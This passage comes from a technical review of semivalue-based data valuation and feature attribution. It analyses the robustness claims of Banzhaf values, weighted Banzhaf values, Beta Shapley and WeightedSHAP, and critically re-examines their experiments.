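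Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, replied that a weighted Banzhaf value with $t$ different from 1/2 often does better. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, studied robustness to the choice of performance measure instead. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) continues the work on Banzhaf values for training data, although a nearest-neighbour classifier has no random training step to protect against.

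### Which pairs of players the theorem covers

The difference between two players' attributions has a simple form. Coalitions that contain both players, or neither, cancel out, which leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} r_{|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \right], \qquad r_s = p_s + p_{s+1}.$$

The bracket is the change in $v$ when $i$ replaces $j$ in a coalition and the other members stay the same. There are $2^{n-2}$ possible sets $S$ of other members, and their weights $r_{|S|}$ add up to 1.

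If two players contribute almost equally, a tiny error can swap their order under any rule. Wang and Jia therefore consider only pairs that $v$ clearly separates. They call $i$ and $j$ $\tau$-distinguishable if, for every size $s$ from 0 to $n-2$, the average of the bracket over the sets $S$ of that size is at least $\tau$.

In the four-feature model, $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$, replacing $b$ with $a$ raises the output by 10 whichever of $c$ and $d$ are present, so $a$ and $b$ are 10-distinguishable. Replacing $d$ with $c$ lowers the output by 7 unless both $a$ and $b$ are present, when it raises the output by 17. The average change is therefore $-7$, $-7$ and $17$ when zero, one and two of the other features are present, so $c$ and $d$ are not distinguishable in either direction for any positive $\tau$.

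When the pair is $\tau$-distinguishable, every semivalue scores $i$ at least $\tau$ higher than $j$, because the weights $r$ add up to 1. The theorem therefore covers only pairs that all semivalues rank the same way. It gives no reason to prefer the Banzhaf order of $c$ and $d$ to the Shapley order.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia measure the error in $\hat v$, the noisy version of $v$, by its Euclidean length $\|\hat v - v\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions. The safety margin of a semivalue is the length of the smallest error that can make two $\tau$-distinguishable players tie or switch order, taken over every $v$ and every such pair.

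Since $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is a linear function of $v$, the shortest error that closes the gap changes each entry of $v$ in proportion to its coefficient. Its length is the gap divided by the length of the list of coefficients. The smallest possible gap is $\tau$. Each set $S$ supplies two coefficients, $r_{|S|}$ for $S \cup \{i\}$ and $-r_{|S|}$ for $S \cup \{j\}$, so the margin is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2 \sum_S r_{|S|}^2}}.$$

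To make the margin large, one has to make the sum of squares small while the weights still add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$1 = \Big( \sum_S r_{|S|} \Big)^2 \le 2^{n-2} \sum_S r_{|S|}^2,$$

with equality only if all the weights $r$ are equal. The Banzhaf value has $r = 1/2^{n-2}$ for every $S$, so it reaches the largest possible margin, $2^{(n-3)/2}\,\tau$. Put less formally, anyone trying to reverse an order with as little interference as possible would alter the coalitions with the largest weights, and under equal weights no coalition is a better target than another.

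Wang and Jia's published margins are all larger than these by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, because their proof defines both coefficients for each $S$ but includes only one in the sum of squares. In the four-feature model, the leave-one-out gap between $a$ and $b$ is $v(\{a,c,d\}) - v(\{b,c,d\}) = 17 - 7 = 10$. Changing both values to 12 makes $a$ and $b$ tie. This change has length $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.07, so the published formula's margin of 10 is too large. The extra factor is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

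For 20 players the margins are:

| Rule | Published margin | Corrected margin | Banzhaf margin divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $0.71\tau$ | 512 |
| Shapley | $13.0\tau$ | $9.2\tau$ | 39 |
| Banzhaf | $512\tau$ | $362\tau$ | 1 |

Shapley's margin is low because a few coalitions dominate each comparison between two players $i$ and $j$. With 20 players there are about a million coalitions, but four of them account for 94% of the sum of squares: $i$ alone, $j$ alone, everyone except $i$, and everyone except $j$. Leave-one-out uses only the last two.

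Wang and Jia suggest that the ranking of these margins explains why Shapley values have often beaten leave-one-out values at finding bad training data. But they also note that Shapley values do better even when training is deterministic, so the ranking can only be part of the explanation.

### Other weights with the same margin

The margin depends only on the sums of neighbouring weights, $p_s + p_{s+1}$, so on a fixed set of players, some other rules have the same margin as Banzhaf. One averages a player's marginal contributions only over coalitions with an even number of members. Wang and Jia set such rules aside because there is no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently.

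The rival rules rank players in the same order as Banzhaf. The gaps between players' attributions also depend only on the sums of neighbouring weights, so a rule with the same sums as Banzhaf gives the same gaps for every $v$. Its attributions can differ from the Banzhaf values only by the same amount for every player, and that amount is a multiple of the interaction term that contains all $n$ players. The four-feature model has no such term, so the even-size rule gives exactly the Banzhaf values of 26, 16, 6 and 7.

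With four or more players, no other rule that comes from a distribution of $t$, the probability that each other player is present, matches Banzhaf's margin. Equal sums require $t$ to average 1/2 and $t^2$ to average 1/4, so $t$ has zero variance and is always 1/2. With three players, $t$ only has to average 1/2, so the Shapley value has the same margin as Banzhaf.

### How far the values move

Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest Lipschitz constant of all semivalues, $1/2^{n/2-1}$ for $n$ players. A semivalue's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that the length of the error in the list of attributions is never more than $L$ times the length of the error in $v$. For 20 players, the constant is 1/512 (about 0.002) for Banzhaf, 0.32 for Shapley and 4.6 for leave-one-out.

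The Shapley figure overstates how much noise can disturb a ranking, because it comes from errors in the outputs for the full and empty coalitions. These errors move every Shapley value by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Any rule that satisfies efficiency is affected by such errors, because the total of its values must change with $v(N)$. Wang and Jia prefer to compare rankings because semivalues differ in scale, so the same absolute change may matter more for one than for another. In the earlier example with ten required conditions, an error negligible relative to the Shapley values of 0.1 could exceed the Banzhaf values of 0.002.

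### What remains of the advantage with a limited budget

Banzhaf's margin doubles with every two extra players, but the error also gains entries. If the typical (root-mean-square) error per coalition is $e$, the error's total length is $2^{n/2} e$, which grows at the same rate as the margin. The Banzhaf guarantee therefore holds only while $e$ is below about $0.35\tau$, whether there are 10 players or 1,000. Banzhaf's advantage is that this tolerance per coalition doesn't shrink as players are added, whereas Shapley's is already down to $0.009\tau$ for 20 players.

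These thresholds refer to the worst possible error, which pushes every coalition's score in exactly the wrong direction. Wang and Jia chose the worst case partly because the distribution of training noise is hard to derive. Even for a one-variable linear regression that starts from random weights, they found that the validation error follows a distribution with no usable formula. Software bugs, hardware faults or attacks can also make scores wrong. Wang and Jia still list the choice as a limitation, since ordinary training noise is not adversarial and mostly cancels when averaged over many coalitions.

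No one retrains a network on each of a million coalitions, so in practice the values are estimated from samples. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their theorem concerns exact semivalues and that a margin for sampled values would depend on the estimator as well as the rule. appliedAI's *variance reduced data shapley*, a summary of later work, likewise separates noise in $v$ from the variance that sampling adds.

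A short calculation shows how much of the advantage is left. Suppose the budget is $m$ evaluations, each with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. If an estimator draws coalition $T$ with probability $\pi_T$, and $a_T$ is the coefficient of $v(T)$ in $\phi_i - \phi_j$, it has to weight each draw by $a_T/\pi_T$. The noise then contributes a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} \sum_T \frac{a_T^2}{\pi_T}$$

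to the estimated difference. For Banzhaf, drawing all coalitions with equal probability makes the sum equal to 8. For Shapley, a good choice is to draw a coalition of size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{k(n-k)}$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. The table compares the resulting standard deviations, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt m$.

| Rule and way of sampling | 20 players | 2,000 players |
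|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, all coalitions equally likely | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Shapley, sizes chosen as above | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Shapley, random orders of all players | 8.9 | 89 |
| Leave-one-out, each coalition repeated $m/n$ times | 6.3 | 63 |

With equal evaluation budgets, the noise in a Shapley comparison of 20 players is about 1.3 times that in a Banzhaf comparison, much less than the factor of 39 suggested by the margins. The factor stays below 1.6 for any number of players. This calculation leaves out the error from sampling only some coalitions, which differs between the rules and depends on $v$. But it shows that Banzhaf's exponential advantage depends on giving every coalition exactly one noisy evaluation. Choosing which coalitions to evaluate can remove most of Shapley's disadvantage.

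The third row matters for the experiments because random orders are a common way to estimate Shapley values. One pass through $n$ players takes $n$ evaluations and yields one marginal contribution per player. With 2,000 players, this method leaves 32 times as much noise in a comparison as the Banzhaf estimator.

### The CIFAR10 test

Wang and Jia's best-known experiment used 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, with wrong labels on 10% of them. For each rule, they drew 50,000 coalitions and trained a small neural network on each coalition five times, using a different random seed each time. This gave five sets of values per rule, each of which ranked the images. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the five rankings agreed.

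The average correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out. Under Shapley and leave-one-out, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half of the ranking stayed there in all five runs. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 6% would stay there.

These numbers reflect the choice of estimator at least as much as the choice of rule. For Banzhaf, Wang and Jia used their sample-reuse estimator, which uses every evaluated coalition to estimate every image's value, so each value drew on all 50,000 samples. For Shapley, they used random orders. If each of the 50,000 samples was one coalition, as their description suggests, that budget covered only 25 random orders of the 2,000 images, so each Shapley value was an average of 25 marginal contributions. They acknowledge in the appendix that the results depend on the estimators, and say they chose the best known one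 for each rule.

All five runs also used the same sampled coalitions. If an image happened to fall into more of the high-scoring coalitions, its estimate was too high in all five runs. Such shared errors can raise the correlation between the runs' rankings for any rule estimated by sampling. They probably raised it most for Banzhaf, because its estimator compares the scores of unrelated coalitions, while estimators that use random orders compare coalitions that differ by one image. The 0.856 therefore measures how repeatable the estimates were, and their agreement with the true Banzhaf order may be much lower.

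Two further tests vary the amount of noise. In the first, Wang and Jia averaged each coalition's score over more or fewer training runs, on datasets of 200 and 500 points. Banzhaf's ranking stayed closest to a reference computed from 50 runs per coalition, and its lead grew as the noise increased. Every rule used 2,000 coalitions, enough for ten passes through the smaller dataset and four through the larger, so the same objection applies.

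The second test avoids this problem. With only ten training points, Wang and Jia could compute every value exactly and add independent random errors of equal size to all 1,024 scores. The Banzhaf values again kept their order best, as the theory predicts for this kind of noise.

### Reweighting data and finding wrong labels

A stable ranking is useful only if it is also accurate. Wang and Jia tested this on 13 classification datasets with neural networks, using 100,000 evaluations for each rule estimated by sampling. The first task was to retrain a network with more weight on the more valuable points. Banzhaf gave the highest accuracy outright on 10 of the 13 datasets and tied with Shapley on another. Its leads over the next best method were small, at most 1.1 percentage points, and on four of the ten datasets they were no larger than the standard error.

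In the second task, they gave 10% of the points a wrong label and marked the lowest-valued 10% as suspect. Because the two shares are equal, the F1 score is the fraction of marked points that were mislabeled. Marking at random would score about 0.10. Banzhaf was best on 6 of the 13 datasets, Shapley and Beta(4, 1) on three each, and leave-one-out on one. Shapley was far ahead on Fraud, with 0.65 against 0.47, and on Wind, with 0.57 against 0.36.

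Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf's performance on this task as the best overall. It has the most wins, but the average over all 13 datasets is slightly higher for Shapley, 0.35 against 0.33. The pattern behind these averages is more informative:

| Datasets | Banzhaf, average F1 | Shapley, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The four largest | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| The nine with 200 points | 0.39 | 0.44 |

A budget of 100,000 evaluations allows 50 random orders on 2,000 points and 500 on 200 points. Banzhaf beat Shapley on all four datasets where Shapley's estimates were poorest, and lost on average where they were better. Banzhaf's advantage in finding wrong labels therefore probably comes from its estimator, which works better when the budget is small compared with the number of points, rather than from its weights. That is still a good practical reason to use it on large datasets.

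### Noise that changes with the size of the coalition

Li and Yu also consider training noise, but they assume a specific model of the noise instead of the worst case. Each player $i$ has two random numbers with mean zero, one that applies when $i$ is absent and one that applies when $i$ is present. The error in $v(S)$ is the product of the applicable numbers over all players. The pairs for different players are independent, and every pair has the same variance $\sigma_{11}$ for the "absent" number, variance $\sigma_{22}$ for the "present" number, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$ between the two. Li and Yu call this Kronecker noise, after the matrix product that builds the errors' full covariance matrix from these three values.

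The variance of the error in $v(S)$ is then $\sigma_{11}^{\,n-|S|}\,\sigma_{22}^{\,|S|}$. Each player who joins multiplies it by $\sigma_{22}/\sigma_{11}$, so the variance rises with coalition size if this ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Errors in two coalitions can also be correlated, by an amount that depends on how many members they share.

To compare semivalues, Li and Yu ask how uncertain the whole list of attributions can be, given this noise. They measure uncertainty by entropy, and for a fixed table of covariances the entropy is largest when the errors are Gaussian. Minimising the worst case then amounts to minimising the determinant of the attributions' covariance matrix, which describes the volume of the cloud that repeated runs would trace out. If $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, the best semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

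$$t^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}},$$

and with four or more players no other semivalue does as well.

The formula is easiest to understand when $\sigma_{12} = 0$, so that errors in different coalitions are uncorrelated. In the linear fit whose slopes are the weighted Banzhaf values, each extra member multiplies a coalition's weight by $t/(1-t)$. It also divides the noise variance by $\sigma_{11}/\sigma_{22}$, which equals $t/(1-t)$ when $t = t^* = \sigma_{11}/(\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22})$. The fit then weights each coalition in inverse proportion to its noise variance, as is standard in regression when some observations are more reliable than others. If the "absent" variance is three times the "present" one, large coalitions are more reliable and $t^*$ is 0.75. If the two variances are equal, $t^*$ is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia's result.

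Li and Yu's criterion measures only how much the attributions vary between runs, not how far apart the players' attributions are. A rule can therefore score well by giving stable values that barely differ between players. The safety margin avoids this weakness.

### Testing the noise model

Li and Yu first added artificial Kronecker noise to exact scores for ten training points. The predicted $t^*$ preserved the order well, and Banzhaf was not always the best choice. But the noise was extreme, since with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the error variance for the empty coalition is about 59,000 times that for the full one.

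They then fitted the model to real training noise on the iris and phoneme datasets, again with ten training points. The fitted weighted Banzhaf values had the most consistent rankings and the lowest variance of all the rules they tried. But the fitted $t^*$ was 0.5255 for iris and 0.5341 for phoneme, so close to 1/2 that these tests give little evidence against the ordinary Banzhaf value.

Larger experiments that don't use the noise model give stronger evidence against a universal $t = 1/2$. On 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training points, Li and Yu computed weighted Banzhaf values for 21 settings of $t$ between 0 and 1 and compared the rankings from ten random seeds. The rankings were most consistent at $t = 1/2$ on only one dataset, at a smaller $t$ on 16, and at a larger $t$ on three. Li and Yu also flipped 20% of the labels and looked for the setting that detected the most flipped labels.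 The table shows results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Most consistent $t$ | Rank correlation at that $t$ | Banzhaf | Shapley | Best $t$ for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| default | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

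The comparison between settings of $t$ is fairer than the earlier ones between Banzhaf and Shapley, because nearly all the settings used the same kind of estimator. The Shapley column again comes from random orders, with about 400 passes for 1,000 points. Li and Yu picked the best $t$ for each dataset after seeing the results, so the best correlations are somewhat inflated. Even so, the rise from 0.73 to 0.96 on the gas dataset is too large to attribute to choosing among 21 settings.

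On all 20 datasets, the $t$ that gave the most consistent ranking was different from the $t$ that found the most wrong labels. On 2dplanes, $t = 0.80$ gave the most consistent ranking, but $t = 0.05$ was best at finding wrong labels, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.35 for Banzhaf. Overall, $t = 0.05$ was the best setting for finding wrong labels on 13 of the 20 datasets.

The two papers' results also conflict on individual datasets. On Wind, Wang and Jia found Shapley well ahead of Banzhaf at detecting wrong labels, whereas Li and Yu found the reverse, with scores of 0.36 for Shapley and 0.62 for Banzhaf. Wang and Jia used neural networks and 200 points, while Li and Yu used logistic regression trained very briefly on 1,000 points. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best in every setting, but leave open how to identify the right one in advance.

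### When feature attributions are noisy

If the model is deterministic and the baseline is fixed, the outputs have no noise, so the safety margin is no reason to choose Banzhaf over Shapley. The attributions may still contain sampling error if there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all, but that error comes from the estimation method rather than the model's outputs.

Noise appears when the model's own output is random, as with a language model that samples its words, or when the user estimates a marginal or conditional average from a few random replacements for the absent features. With random replacements, the full coalition has zero error because it has no absent features. For the other coalitions, the error depends on which features are missing and need not fall steadily as coalitions grow.

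The four-feature model illustrates this. Suppose the replacement for each absent feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance of the output from a single random draw is:

| Absent features | Variance of one draw |
|---|---|
| all four | 345 |
| only $a$ | 729 |
| only $d$ | 12 |
| none | 0 |

Drawing a value for $a$ alone produces more noise than drawing values for all four, because $b$ and $c$ are then present and the output jumps between 7 and 61. This fits neither equal noise on every coalition nor Li and Yu's steady change with size. A user who wants to choose $t$ based on noise would first have to measure the noise by evaluating some coalitions of each size repeatedly.

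Reducing the noise is usually easier. One way is to fix one set of replacement rows and use all of them for every coalition. With a deterministic model, $v$ is then exact for that set, and repeated runs give identical attributions. The attributions may still depend on which rows the user picked, and the user can check this by repeating the calculation with a second set.

The other way is to take more draws. Suppose there are ten features, the user evaluates all 1,024 coalitions with the same number of draws each, and the noise is independent and equal in size. The noise in a comparison of two features is then 2.7 times as large for Shapley as for Banzhaf. Matching Banzhaf's precision would take about 7.5 times as many draws if the user spread them evenly, but only about 36% more if most of the draws went to the smallest and largest coalitions. When the increase is that small, a user who wants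 attributions that add up to the prediction has little reason to give up Shapley values because of noise.

Wang and Jia cite one piece of evidence from feature attribution, an earlier study of tree models that found Banzhaf values much more robust than Shapley values at low numerical precision. They take this as support for their theorem. The support is indirect, because the rounding errors build up inside the algorithm that computes the attributions, while the theorem is about errors in $v$. The finding is still useful for deep trees and low-precision hardware.

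## Choosing weights by where the signal lies: Beta Shapley and WeightedSHAP

A player's marginal contribution depends on which other players are present, so it can vary widely even when every value of $v$ is exact. In the four-feature model, $b$ adds 0, 20 or 44 to the output. When the players are training points, a point's value also depends on which other points were sampled from the population. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou call this variation noise too, but the Banzhaf value's safety margin guards against a different kind of noise. This variation remains when training is deterministic, and repeating the training runs doesn't reduce it.

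*Beta Shapley* argues that this noise does the least harm in small coalitions, so the weights should favour them. *WeightedSHAP*, a later paper on features by the same researchers, found large coalitions more useful.

### Why small coalitions might deserve more weight

The argument follows one training point, while the other $n-1$ points are independent draws from the same population. Let $j$ be the size of a coalition after the point has joined, and average the point's marginal contribution over all coalitions of that size. For large $n$, the variance of this average from one sample to another is approximately

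$$\frac{j^2\,\zeta_1}{n},$$

where $\zeta_1$ measures how much a single companion matters. It is the variance of the expected marginal contribution once we know one other member of the coalition. Large coalitions drawn from the same $n$ points share many members, so averaging over them removes less of the variation. Meanwhile the signal, the expected marginal contribution, usually gets weaker. A model that has already learned from many points gains little from one more. When $v$ is a log-likelihood, the gain shrinks like $1/j^2$ under mild conditions. Kwon and Zou conclude that the ratio of signal to noise should fall as coalitions grow.

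Their theorem requires $j$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. This doesn't set an exact limit for any one dataset, but with 200 points $\sqrt n$ is about 14, and Shapley puts 93% of its weight on larger sizes. So the theorem doesn't cover most of the sizes that Kwon and Zou want to give less weight. It also assumes that the variance of a single marginal contribution is at most some fixed multiple of $j\zeta_1$. Hoeffding proved in 1948 that the ratio of this variance to $j\zeta_1$ is at least 1, but Kwon and Zou know of no proof of an upper bound. They checked the assumption only numerically, in linear and logistic regression, where the ratio fell as coalitions grew.

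The variance need not grow like $j^2$, because $\zeta_1$ in the formula also depends on the coalition size $j$ and can shrink quickly as $j$ grows. Suppose $v(S)$ is minus the squared error of the average of $S$ as an estimate of the population mean, and the point of interest lies one standard deviation from that mean. For large $j$, $\zeta_1$ then shrinks like $1/j^4$, so the variance falls like $1/j^2$. The signal also falls like $1/j^2$, while the standard deviation falls only like $1/j$. The signal-to-noise ratio still declines, as Kwon and Zou expect, but it does so because the signal shrinks faster than the noise, not because the variance grows.

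For larger coalitions, the evidence comes from simulations. With 500 points from generalised linear models, the ratio generally declined as coalition size grew, as it did on four real datasets. In a second check, closer to what users need, Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 200 points and compared the average marginal contributions of correct and mislabeled points. The two groups differed clearly in small coalitions, but beyond a size of 150 their confidence bands overlapped on all four datasets in the main comparison.

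None of this carries over directly to features. A model's features are not random draws from a population of features, so the theorem has no counterpart for them.

### What Beta Shapley gained in experiments

Kwon and Zou tested the idea on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression, which has no training noise. They valued 200 points at a time and repeated the experiment 50 times. They flipped 10% of the labels both among these points and in the validation set, so $v$ was computed using some wrong labels. The table gives averages over the datasets for two tasks, finding the flipped labels and training a model on 50 points chosen by value.

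| Rule | Other points present, on average | Finding wrong labels, F1 | Accuracy with 50 chosen points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO-First | 1 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 12 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 40 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 100 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 159 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.178 | 0.564 |

The largest differences are at the bottom. Choosing the 50 points at random gave an accuracy of 0.722, better than choosing them by leave-one-out or Beta(1, 4). The gains over Shapley are smaller but fairly consistent. Beta(4, 1) found wrong labels better than Shapley on all 15 datasets, and Beta(16, 1) did so on 13 and tied on one. Almost half of Beta(16, 1)'s average lead comes from two datasets, Fraud and Apsfail. LOO-First, which uses only coalitions of one other point, did slightly worse than the two Beta rules because models often fail to train on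 so little data.

These results are better evidence about the weights than most comparisons of this kind, because Kwon and Zou kept sampling until they met a strict convergence test instead of stopping at a fixed budget. But their detection rule makes the scores harder to interpret. It split the values into two clusters and marked every point at or below the lower cluster's mean, so the scores depend on the gaps between values as well as on their order.

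Beta(16, 1) also did best on real label errors. Across ten pairs of easily confused classes from the CIFAR100 image collection, its average F1 was 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for the specialised method that had originally found those errors. In Li and Yu's later tests, the best setting for finding wrong labels was usually $t = 0.05$, close to the average $t$ of 0.06 under Beta(16, 1).

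Shapley did best when Kwon and Zou removed points from the full dataset, lowest value first, and retrained after each removal. Beta(16, 1) did best in the reverse task, where they started with ten random points and added the most valuable ones first. They scored both tasks over 100 steps, so the training set shrinks from 199 points to 100 in the removal task and grows from 11 to 110 in the addition task. Each winner puts substantial weight on the training-set sizes used in its task. The signal at those sizes also has to be strong enough to measure. If matching the sizes were enough, leave-one-out would have done well at removal.

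Kwon and Zou also show that, for a broad class of estimators, sampling training points in proportion to the size of their Beta Shapley values gives the smallest possible variance in the limit of large datasets. The formal version covers every rule with $\beta \ge 1$, including Shapley, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

### When training is random as well

The order changed when neural networks replaced logistic regression. In Wang and Jia's test for wrong labels, Shapley beat Beta(16, 1) on seven of nine datasets, with an average F1 of 0.44 against 0.38. Beta(4, 1) averaged 0.42. Their 2DPlanes row repeats the same numbers for different Beta rules and may contain a copying error, but leaving it out doesn't change the order of the averages.

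The score of a network trained on very few points may well be mostly luck, which would hurt Beta(16, 1) more than Shapley. The two experiments also used different models and different rules for marking suspects, so training randomness may not be the whole explanation. Still, whether giving more weight to very small coalitions helps seems to depend on whether the learner behaves predictably when data are scarce.

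Wang and Jia give no Beta Shapley results for their four largest datasets because, they report, numerical instability made the method unusable with 1,000 points or more. The most likely cause is the binomial coefficient that counts the coalitions of each size. The total weight of a size is this count times the weight of each coalition. With about 1,030 other players, the largest count exceeds what a double-precision number can hold, while the weights become extremely small. Their product stays within range, so computing it without forming either factor avoids the problem.

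*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives a recurrence for the weight of a single coalition. Multiplying by the ratio of neighbouring binomial coefficients turns it into one for the total weight $c_s$ of size $s$:

$$c_0 = \prod_{k=0}^{n-2} \frac{k+\alpha}{k+\alpha+\beta}, \qquad c_s = c_{s-1}\,\frac{(n-s)(s-1+\beta)}{s\,(n-1-s+\alpha)}.$$

For Beta(16, 1) with 2,000 points, $c_0$ is $16/2015$, or about 0.008, and every later weight is also between 0 and 1. A programmer can check that the weights add up to 1, or avoid computing them by sampling the coalition size instead. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes Beta Shapley as drawing this size from a beta-binomial distribution, which standard statistical libraries can sample.

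The instability thus comes from the arithmetic and is not evidence against the values themselves. Choosing $\alpha$ for large datasets is harder. Beta(16, 1) pairs a point with 12 others when $n = 200$, but with about 118 when $n = 2{,}000$. Keeping that number at 12 would require an $\alpha$ of around 165. Kwon and Zou's detection experiments all used 200 points, so they can't show whether the best coalition size stays fixed or grows in proportion to the dataset.

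### The opposite pattern for correlated features

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou define $v$ by the conditional average. Their main example has 100 equally correlated features, and the outcome depends only on the first 20, whose coefficients fall from 1 to 0.81. They fit a linear model to 10,000 cases and explain its predictions for 100 new ones.

Their formula for the marginal contributions shows why large coalitions help here. The table gives the number that multiplies a feature's own value in its average marginal contribution, when the correlation is 0.6 and the model has the true coefficients.

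| Features already in the coalition | Strongest feature | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

On its own, an irrelevant feature looks nearly as important as the strongest one, because both carry much information about the 20 features that matter. Once the other 99 features are known, an irrelevant feature adds no information. The last marginal contribution, or leave-one-out value, therefore cleanly separates relevant features from irrelevant ones.

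Kwon and Zou judge an attribution by its recovery error. They reveal features in order of absolute attribution and sum the prediction error over the steps. Leave-one-out had a lower recovery error than Shapley at correlations of 0.2 and 0.6, and scoring each feature by its contribution to the empty coalition gave the highest error.

The last marginal contribution was also the hardest to estimate. It is a small difference between two large, nearly equal numbers, and in practice a neural network has to estimate both. Kwon and Zou's measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it divides each error by the larger of the true and estimated contributions. For the 80 irrelevant features, the true contribution is close to zero, so even a tiny absolute error can count as nearly 100%.

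The contrast with training data arises partly because the two papers define a strong signal differently. In *Beta Shapley*, a strong signal is a marginal contribution that is large compared with its variation. By that standard, the last contribution would look poor for features too, since it is small and hard to estimate. *WeightedSHAP* instead judges the signal by how well it orders features for recovering the prediction. Small contributions can give a good order if those of irrelevant features are even smaller.

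The pattern also depends on the conditional average. With a fixed baseline, a feature in a linear model adds its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, whichever coalition it joins, so every semivalue would give the same attributions. The 80 irrelevant features would get approximately zero. Someone who wants to know how such a model uses its features can solve the problem by changing $v$, without changing the weights.

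### How WeightedSHAP picks its weights

Since large coalitions gave the best order and the worst estimates, Kwon and Zou combine sizes and let the data decide how. For each input, the procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the conditional averages with a surrogate, a neural network trained to predict the model's output from part of the input. The surrogate needs training only once.
2. Add features in random orders to estimate each feature's average marginal contribution at every coalition size.
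3. Combine these averages under each candidate weighting. Kwon and Zou say they used 13, though their list has 12: the two extreme sizes and ten Beta rules from Beta(16, 1) to Beta(1, 32), with Shapley among them.
4. Rank the features under each weighting, compute the recovery error, and keep the weighting with the lowest error.

The search adds almost nothing to the cost. On a fraud-detection dataset, estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per input and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds. In the example with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6, the results were:

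| Method | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP halves the recovery error, and its estimation error lies between the other two. But WeightedSHAP can't have a higher recovery error than Shapley on any input, because Shapley is one of the candidates and the procedure keeps whichever scores best. Kwon and Zou say this too, and add that more candidates guarantee a better result. More candidates do guarantee a lower error, but they may not give a truer picture of the model.

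Choosing a rule separately for each input widens the gap further. If one rule has errors of 1 and 3 on two inputs and another has errors of 3 and 1, both average 2, but picking the better rule for each input gives an average of 1. Some of the drop from 1.49 to 0.77 must come from this effect, but the reported averages don't show how much.

With two features, revealing the feature with the larger absolute leave-one-out value first always gives the lowest error. This is because revealing feature 1 first leaves an error of $|v(N) - v(\{1\})|$, which is the absolute leave-one-out value of feature 2. Kwon and Zou use two-feature models to argue that Shapley sometimes picks the less influential feature first. Since no ranking can beat leave-one-out on this score, their examples show only that Shapley sometimes disagrees with leave-one-out.

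### Tests on other scores

Kwon and Zou also measured how well the revealed features predict the true outcome, which the procedure doesn't optimise directly. With boosted trees on four regression and eight classification datasets, WeightedSHAP generally matched or beat Shapley on this score. This is better evidence, though not fully independent, since this score and the optimised one are both calculated by revealing the features in the same order.

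On the airfoil dataset, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, lower than Shapley reached with any number of features. With all the features revealed, both methods must give the same prediction and the same error. Oddly, then, the ten features predicted the outcome better than the complete input did. That may be useful for prediction, but an explanation is supposed to reproduce what the model does with the complete input.

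The datasets also suited the method. Before training, Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding artificial ones. These were correlated with the original features but had no direct link to the outcome, as in the linear example where large coalitions helped. To compare the two methods on images of handwritten digits, they picked cases where the recovery errors differed significantly, so those images don't show typical behaviour.

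A fairer test would be to choose one weighting on some of the inputs and compare it with Shapley on the rest, using a second surrogate to compute the scores. Otherwise the chosen weighting can score well because of the first surrogate's errors.

### What changes when each input has its own weights

WeightedSHAP returns a semivalue for any single input, but the method as a whole is not a semivalue because its weights depend on $v$. It is therefore not linear, though it still satisfies symmetry and gives 7 to a feature that always adds 7.

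In the four-feature model, Shapley, leave-one-out and every Beta rule with $\beta > 1$ rank the features $a, b, c, d$. They tie for the lowest recovery error among the candidates, 89, because the error depends only on the order of the features. Kwon and Zou's algorithm settles ties in favour of the candidate it tries last. In their list that is Beta(1, 32), which gives attributions of about 52, 42, 23 and 7. If Shapley came last, the attributions would be 28, 18, 8 and 7. The sizes of the attributions therefore depend here on the order of the candidate list.

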